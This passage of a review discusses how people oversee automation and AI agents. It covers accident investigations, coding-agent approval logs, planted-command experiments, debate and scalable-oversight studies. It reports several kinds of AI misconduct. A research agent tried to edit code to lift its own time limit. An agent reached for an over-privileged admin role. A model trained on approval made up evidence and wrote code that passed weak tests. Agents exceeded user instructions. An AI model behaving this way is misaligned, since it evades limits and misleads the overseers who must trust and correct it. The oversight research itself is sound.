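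In the simulations, the human's personality strongly influenced the results. With real people, the design of the AI mattered much more, and transparency had the largest effect. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers need to check simulated results against real participants. The advice is sound, but the comparison is uneven. The simulations had equal numbers of agreeable and disagreeable users, whereas only 25 of the 290 real participants scored low on agreeableness. The experiment with people therefore had little chance of detecting an effect of that trait. It also had only about 12 participants for each version of the AI in each scenario.

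Transparency mainly improved people's experience of the conversation. An overseer would instead need help noticing that the AI was hiding something. Displayed reasoning can expose a secret if it happens to mention it, but Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Someone who had come to like an AI for its openness could then be easier to mislead.

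### What happened to the correction

These experiments gave people very different amounts of influence over the machine. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, one participant monitored four agents that detected objects during a mission. Depending on the condition, the agents left the participant to identify the object, suggested an identification, marked the object subject to the participant's approval, or marked it and let the participant change the mark if necessary.

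| Study | Who could start an exchange | What the person could say | What the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | The robot | Yes, or no and one of three alternatives | Nothing in the simulation |
| Lakhmani | The robot | An answer about their own reasoning | At most, the robot's displayed estimate of that reasoning |
| Fong and colleagues | Either, but people could ask only three fixed questions | Commands, answers and safety limits | Whether the robot moved, and when it would stop |
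| *Teammates Instead of Tools* | The agents, by detecting an object | Its identity, or a change to the agent's mark | The identification of that object |
| Cohen and colleagues | Either | Anything, in up to 20 turns | The rest of the conversation |

Wright and colleagues' robot always included the right answer among its three alternatives, so participants never had to explain an error the designers had not foreseen. This makes the task easier to score but removes much of the difficulty of correcting a machine. Someone who sees a man delivering a parcel needs to be able to say so, even if the menu offers only an attacker, a passer-by and a person trying to get in. Free conversation with a language model solves this problem, but researchers then have to work out whether the model understood the correction.

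None of these studies measured whether a correction prevented the machine from making the same mistake later. The experiments on mutual adaptation came closer, but in those the robot learned how willing its partner was to follow it.

A machine that learns from corrections also has to determine what each one applies to. Mirsky and colleagues note that feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken inference about someone's goal, a general preference, or the limits of what the machine may do. If a user tells an AI assistant not to move Thursday's meeting, the assistant could infer that this meeting is important, that Thursdays are busy, or that it should never move a meeting without asking. The first inference may be too narrow to prevent the next mistake, and the last may lead to so many questions that the user starts to ignore them, as Fong's drivers did.

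An experiment could test this by having people correct a machine and then giving it new cases, some that are similar to the corrected one and others that only look similar. It would measure how often the machine gets the similar cases right, to see whether it learned, and how often it gets the others wrong, to see whether it overgeneralized. Some of the corrections should be deliberately wrong, because a machine that accepts every correction will also adopt its supervisor's errors. Mirsky and colleagues would also measure the person, including whether their knowledge and skills last once the machine stops helping. They list learning in both directions among the field's unsolved problems.

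## Accidents and records of systems in use

Unlike most experiments, accident reports and usage records describe people who had often worked with a system for months, on jobs with real consequences. Causes are harder to isolate from these sources than from experiments, but the sources include influences that a laboratory can't easily reproduce, such as long-standing habits, fatigue and staffing decisions made months earlier.

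### The approach to San Francisco

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, summarises its findings in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

The crew's main misunderstanding was about the autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust to keep the aircraft at a chosen speed. The plane was too high, so the pilot at the controls selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The mode started a climb instead, because the plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

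To explain such an accident, investigators have to work out what the crew could see, what they believed and what they could still have done. At 500 feet, the airline's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing unless the approach was stable. It was not stable, because the thrust levers were at idle and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700. But the airspeed had just reached the correct 137 knots, so a pilot who glanced at it would have seen nothing wrong, although it was falling rapidly. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the plane could no longer do so.

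Cox, who investigated flight operations for the NTSB, describes interviews with the pilots in *Automation exceptions and flight path management*. Shortly after the accident, each of the three pilots said that the autothrottle should have engaged automatically and kept the selected speed. The automation had worked exactly as its designers intended, but the crew believed it would control the speed, so they had less reason to watch the speed themselves.

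The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's mishandling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to climb away. It also blamed the crew's fatigue and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. In slides titled *Operational Factors*, the NTSB described the pilot at the controls as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and recommended more flying by hand. This resembles the loss of manual skills that Bainbridge predicted in supervisors of automation. But the NTSB also found that the pilot had received inadequate training in visual approaches, so the pilot may never have acquired some of those skills.

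### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car Uber was using to test automated driving killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. For *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB combined the car's log with video of the operator and records from the service that streamed television to her phone.

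| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle, and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
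| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies.

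The operator's interview alone would have misled the investigators. She told them that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's log contained no such activity, and the streaming records showed a television programme playing throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

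Uber had removed other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

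The NTSB's description of the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency may be too simple. In the laboratory, people neglect reliable automation when other assigned tasks compete for their attention, but this operator's distraction was not an assigned task, and the NTSB itself described it as deliberate. The crash is better evidence about Uber's arrangements. The company made one person the main safeguard in an emergency and seldom checked whether she was watching the road.

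### Judging a decision after the outcome

Hindsight can bias any accident investigation. Once people know how events ended, the important warning stands out from everything else that was happening, and the person who missed it seems careless. Investigators can reduce this bias by finding out what someone who did not know the outcome would have noticed or understood.

After the San Francisco accident, the NTSB asked other aviation professionals about the autothrottle. According to FlightGlobal, a test pilot for the US aviation regulator, who flew an aircraft with a similar system, "did not understand this feature either". The head of training at a large operator of the 777 did not think the feature was widely known among pilots. These answers suggest that the crew's gap in knowledge was common. They do not explain why three pilots failed to watch the airspeed, which was their job regardless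 of what they believed about the autothrottle.

In Tempe, police re-created the scene four days later under the same lighting. An officer in dark clothes stood on the road with a bicycle while another drove the car towards her, and the driver could see her from 637 feet away. But the driver knew where to look and was going 5 mph, so this was an easy test.

The NTSB used a stricter standard to judge what the operator could have done. She had a clear line of sight 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. A driver could have stopped in time from there by braking fully within 3.5 seconds. But the car was still on a curve, where even attentive drivers tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from the point where the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. From that point, the limit was 1.9 seconds.

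The NTSB seems to have calculated these limits by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time remaining. If so, the limits err in the operator's favour. A car braking steadily to a halt covers about half the distance it would at full speed in the same time, so a driver could have started braking a little later and still stopped.

Investigators also have to avoid excusing people on poor evidence. Those who visited the road at the same hour could see considerably farther than the dashboard video suggested. In the video, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which might persuade a viewer that nobody could have stopped.

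### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined several accidents involving automation and the media coverage that followed. Elish argued that people may wrongly hold a person responsible for something an automated system did, although that person had limited control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

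A newspaper column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to Uber's operator and to the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had probably blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) attributes the crash to a succession of six events, five of which were things the crew did or failed to do. But the investigators also made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities, on subjects including certification, training, flight simulators and cockpit design. A news story based only on the six events would lead readers to blame the pilots for problems that the investigators traced beyond the crew.

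The idea fits these accidents only in part. Uber's operator had no control over how the software classified pedestrians, when it braked, or whether she had a colleague beside her. But she could brake or steer at any moment, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so. The Asiana crew could have pushed the thrust levers forward. Neither case qualifies as "limited control" if the term means that a person was physically unable to intervene. If the term also includes fatigue, bad training and confusing design, it covers so many operators that it cannot be used to distinguish unfair blame from fair blame.

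It is still a useful check on an investigation because it draws attention to the people who designed the operator's job. The NTSB's Tempe investigation passes this check. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but addressed all six recommendations to Uber, government bodies and an association of vehicle administrators.

### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents are language models that run commands on a computer, for example to edit files, test a program or delete data. Their makers can log each decision a user makes about them. Most published figures are about Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked users to approve its actions one at a time by default, but they could change this setting.

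In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of agent work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users.

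Anthropic concluded that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but part of the rise in automatic approval could also have other explanations. Some users may have taken a while to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

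Users can interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 32% of interruptions, they wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform the agent in about three turns out of 100.

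Among developers who connected their own software to Anthropic's models, human oversight was also less common on complex tasks, where some form of it accompanied 67% of the agent's actions, compared with 87% on simple tasks. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful, but, like those from Fong's robot, they cover only the problems that the machine detects.

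Anthropic published further figures in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), while explaining why it would replace most approval requests with an automated check. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when agents work longer without interruption, so it had a commercial reason to present manual approval as ineffective.

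### Lapsed attention or a higher level of supervision

Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. Users' settings give this some support. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request. Most of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any command, so they removed far more protection than users may have realised. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

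The rejected plans suggest a different interpretation, because people who turn down 39% of plans are probably reading them. A programmer who has just corrected the agent's plan may sensibly let the agent run 50 routine commands to carry it out. This is close to what Sheridan meant by supervisory control.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person whose approval a process requires and a person who stands outside the process and can change or stop it. On this account, someone who approves few actions but watches the work and stops it when necessary provides oversight, while someone who approves every request as a matter of routine does not.

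Approval rates alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because the log doesn't record how many of the requests should have been approved. A user who rejects three of every 100 commands may have stopped all the harmful ones or none.

The gap between 97% and 39% is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, but they have little reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. The requests are not a random sample of commands, because users who write rules or bypass permission checks see fewer requests. The 97% therefore leaves out many actions that people chose not to review.

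Even a careful reading of an agent's plan misses some errors, because they arise only when the agent carries it out. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account, and an automated check blocked it. A plan to "set up billing access" would have looked harmless, so a reviewer would have had to examine the command itself to catch the problem.

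More detailed logs would help determine whether users read the requests they approve. Users who read them should take longer over dangerous commands than routine ones and reject dangerous commands more often, while users who approve by reflex should treat both about the same. A more direct test is to plant a dangerous command, as Anthropic did in a controlled study of 1,053 testers.

### People who review AI work

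Researchers who spend time with reviewers can learn things that a log does not contain. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, such as calculating a statistic or drawing a graph. Team members examine the results and logs afterwards rather than watching the agents work.

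Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh explain that checking the final result is not enough in science. A result counts as evidence because other scientists can inspect and challenge the method behind it, but an agent may improvise steps that leave no trace in the result. They give the example of a research agent from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the agent tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

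Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can observe what it is doing, have real control over it, and can act in time. Checking these four conditions is more precise than asking whether a human is "in the loop". The Asiana crew could control the thrust but did not understand the autothrottle. Uber's operator had been trained and had a clear view of the road, but the system gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

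The laboratory's team was looking for failures and had time to study the logs. An ordinary user with a deadline would probably find fewer. The fieldwork therefore shows what kinds of error a final result can hide, but not how often users miss them.

Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

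The tutors found the task repetitive and felt cut off from the students and from one another. They also could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the team updated the assistant with them only once. Towards the end, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and a sharing feature that gave them a sense of community. Neither removed their doubts about whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for corrections that have no visible effect.

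If corrections don't change a machine's behavior, it repeats its mistakes, and its reviewers may also stop trying. The study examined what the tutors' work was like, not how many bad answers they missed, so it was not designed to show that reviewers stop trying. Eight tutors on one course are too few to support general claims, and checking a tutoring chatbot's conversations is less urgent than stopping an agent that is about to delete a database.

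Faas and colleagues mention two other studies of real work. One is a year-long study of AI use in radiation oncology, and the other is based on interviews with software developers who oversee agents. Both mainly describe people losing skill and control over their work. Bainbridge expected the loss of skill.

### Errors that leave no record

Logs reliably record what people did. Researchers can use them to establish that experienced users delegate more, that users treat plans differently from single commands, and that many users switch off approval requests. But a log records the approval of a harmful command in the same way as any other approval. The damage may appear weeks later in another system, or nobody may notice it.

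Anthropic looked for such harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. It had a model grade each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check.

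These percentages do not show which method leads to more harm overall, because they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would be seriously harmful, despite the automated group's lower percentage. People may also have chosen different methods for different kinds of work. The analysis could not include harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

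A company could instead give a random sample of approved commands to experts with plenty of time to investigate. The sample would need to be large, because even if the experts examined 300 commands and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 100. At that rate, a developer who approves 100 commands a day would approve about one harmful command a day.

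## Experiments on people overseeing language models

Researchers can tell which approvals were mistaken if they plant errors themselves or use questions that experts have already answered. Some studies on language models test people who supervise an agent's actions, and others test people who judge a model's answers.

### A dangerous command in a coding session

For its August 2026 report, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

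The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
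| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone would have stopped 937 commands, and adding a tester would have raised that to 943. The testers' mistakes overlapped with the check's, although a common reason for keeping a person beside an automated check is that the two make different mistakes. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but would have caught about 16 if they had refused these as often as they refused commands in general. Perhaps commands that got past the check also looked less alarming to people.

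Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate did not change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Dozens of harmless requests may have taught the testers to stop reading, or those who got through more than 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers published three months later, still lists declining scrutiny over a session as a hypothesis to test. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval of agent-written code rose from 27.9% to 42.4% as reviewers gained experience, though better code could explain part of that rise.

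The 13.6% is a hit rate, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the testers' sensitivity, or d′. If they also refused 13.6% of the safe commands, their sensitivity was zero, meaning their refusals did not distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3% of the safe commands, as users do with requests in general, d′ would be about 0.8, and if they refused 0.5%, it would be about 1.5. The check's false-alarm rate is also missing. Blocking 89% of dangerous commands is impressive if the check also blocks 1% of safe commands, but much less so if it blocks half of them.

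Without false-alarm data, the decline is also harder to interpret. Testers may have become less sensitive to danger because they stopped reading the requests, or they may have noticed it just as often but raised their threshold for interrupting the work.

The artificial setting also limits the result. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have approved the command because destroying files in a test environment harms nobody. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the command. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command during routine work, but developers on real projects could do so more or less than 86% of the time.

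### Agents that go beyond their instructions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, and the other 11 were legitimate. One group approved or refused every action, and for another group an AI model reviewed the actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

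Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions. The reported differences between groups imply rates of roughly 54% for the AI reviewer and roughly 60% for the people who judged every action. Most of the actions the user wanted still went ahead in all three groups, so people did not reach these rates by refusing everything.

These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, even though an agent overstepping its instructions can be harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. They had only 18 requests to review, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and they had practised on examples. They were also there to supervise, whereas the testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. The 13.6% therefore isn't a fixed limit on what people can catch. Yan's AI reviewer was a different system from Anthropic's, so the two studies don't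 contradict each other about automated checks.

The rules failed because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day, and they approved many of the unwanted actions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 and 15 ran automatically. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

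People can also check an agent's work after it has finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary log of steps and summaries. In a task to order a pizza with two side dishes, one participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had added three items to the basket, when it contained only two. In a harder task, comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

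The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach had been reasonable. With only twelve participants, the study could not rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the added confidence suggests that a clearer account of an agent's reasoning does not necessarily make people better at checking it. Too much information on the screen can also distract people. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who had to follow an agent's written plan and its live actions side by side often missed actions while looking at the plan.

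### Answering hard questions with a model's help

Researchers who study scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge well without help. To test such a method, they need a task that participants cannot do well alone but that experts can grade.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave participants two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One set came from a collection of school, university and professional exams. The other was about short stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had to answer within five minutes, too little time to read the story. Participants could ask a language model anything, in as many messages as they liked.

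| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, by its best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, but these results come from only four people on each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who did better unaided than the model, because the experiment needed people who lacked the knowledge or skill. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which a real overseer could not. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

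Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and found that on exam questions people were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond one exchange. They suggest that participants may have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. Longer conversations could also be a sign of harder questions, but some arithmetic supports their suggestion. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 57% on four-option questions, as the participants did alone. If that person took the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model was right 57.2% of the time, as it was when asked directly, the score would be 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants scored with the model.

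For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72.0%, and the participants scored 76.8%. Here they could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so they may have checked some of its answers. The calculation is rough, since a model probably does worse than its average on questions that people find hard. But it shows that a team can beat both of its members without the person noticing any of the model's mistakes. This strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

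Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four two-option questions. The model's direct answer was right on three of them, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. After talking to the model, they scored 71%, better than before but worse than the 75% they would have got by always accepting its direct answer.

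Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the others on questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In a second experiment, people researched the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. So looking for evidence does not necessarily protect people from a model's mistakes, particularly if they already expect the model to be right.

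### Debates in front of a human judge

Reading arguments for both options is a simple form of debate, a method that Irving and others proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the judge doesn't need to know the subject.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with questions about a story the judge had not read. The debaters, mostly people standing in for future AI, had the story and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges identified the truth more reliably after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single expert argued for one answer, right or wrong. In debates between people, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, while in consultancy, 52% came from experts obscuring the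 relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore argue that as debaters become more skilled, debate should improve and consultancy should get worse.

Later results were mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that debate has helped most when the debaters have a text that the judge can't see. Otherwise it has not consistently beaten letting judges answer directly. Quotations from the text may explain the difference, since a judge who knows that a quotation is real can rely on at least that. But in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate without a hidden text raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it slightly.

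Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Before and after the debate, each judge chose between a true and a false statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group. In the consultancy group, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

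The improvement is encouraging, but the final score is low, since a judge guessing between two options would be right half the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, so it had fewer false beliefs to correct. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions the judges had not heard debated, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not significant either. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

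Developers might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper. In one version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. A debate that helps a human judge may therefore not help an AI judge.

### Training on what evaluators approve

A model trained on people's approval may become better at getting approval without being right more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate a model's work from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model's two tasks were to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, and to write computer programs.

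Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about the stories, with the text in front of them and three minutes for each question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one that imitated people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers.

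| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they approved | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval went up, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wen and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a false positive, though for an overseer looking for errors it is a miss. They calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate rose because the model's mistakes had become harder to notice, not because it made more of them. On the stories, the trained model made up evidence or quoted selectively.

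The researchers rewarded the model whenever a program it wrote passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because they had found that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests. After training, the model wrote more programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs. Its programs were also more difficult to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

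Later work has considerably weakened the study's evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The model being trained saw only a short opening excerpt of each story, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

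Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on the stories with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave both models the full text, and let the newer model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer gained reward at the expense of the truth. Wen's team told them that the original experiment had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this limit, and that anyone training a real product would treat it as a bug.

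The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and none of the evaluations by people. The evidence that evaluators approved more wrong answers from these particular models therefore stands, but it doesn't show that normal training, with enough information to learn the right answers, would have the same effect. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised satisfaction ratings and the amount of misleading language, but the researchers did not test whether people could detect a model's errors.

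### Dividing the judging between people and AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used human judges only where an AI judge was unsure. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by a Gemini model was accurate. High-quality raters had provided the correct labels. The AI judge searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI judge's confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

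The AI judge was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Giving people these sentences and leaving the rest to the AI produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

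They next tested nine kinds of assistance for the human raters, each with a separate group, and had another group work without help. Only one kind significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences. It showed raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%.

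Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, reaching 86%. But when the AI was wrong, they over-relied on it and did significantly worse than people without help. Showing a verdict with a confidence score had the same effect, even though the score was low on all of these sentences. Showing only a verdict, or two opposing cases side by side as in a short debate, did not cause clear over-reliance. But the opposing cases did not help when the AI was right either, and raters may have ignored them.

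When raters saw the evidence, their majority votes on the uncertain sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3%. Part of this increase may be due to practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, raters without any help averaged 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence made no significant difference, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate than working alone.

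Dividing the work by confidence has a more basic limit, because people don't review the mistakes that the AI judge makes confidently. The judge made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 were in sentences that people saw. The other 125 went uncorrected, so the overall score could not have exceeded 93.5% even if the human raters had made no errors.

This success proved difficult to repeat elsewhere. In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, including spotting lies by a model and unsafe plans by an agent. The majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. They often made different mistakes, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried many methods,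 and the best ones averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

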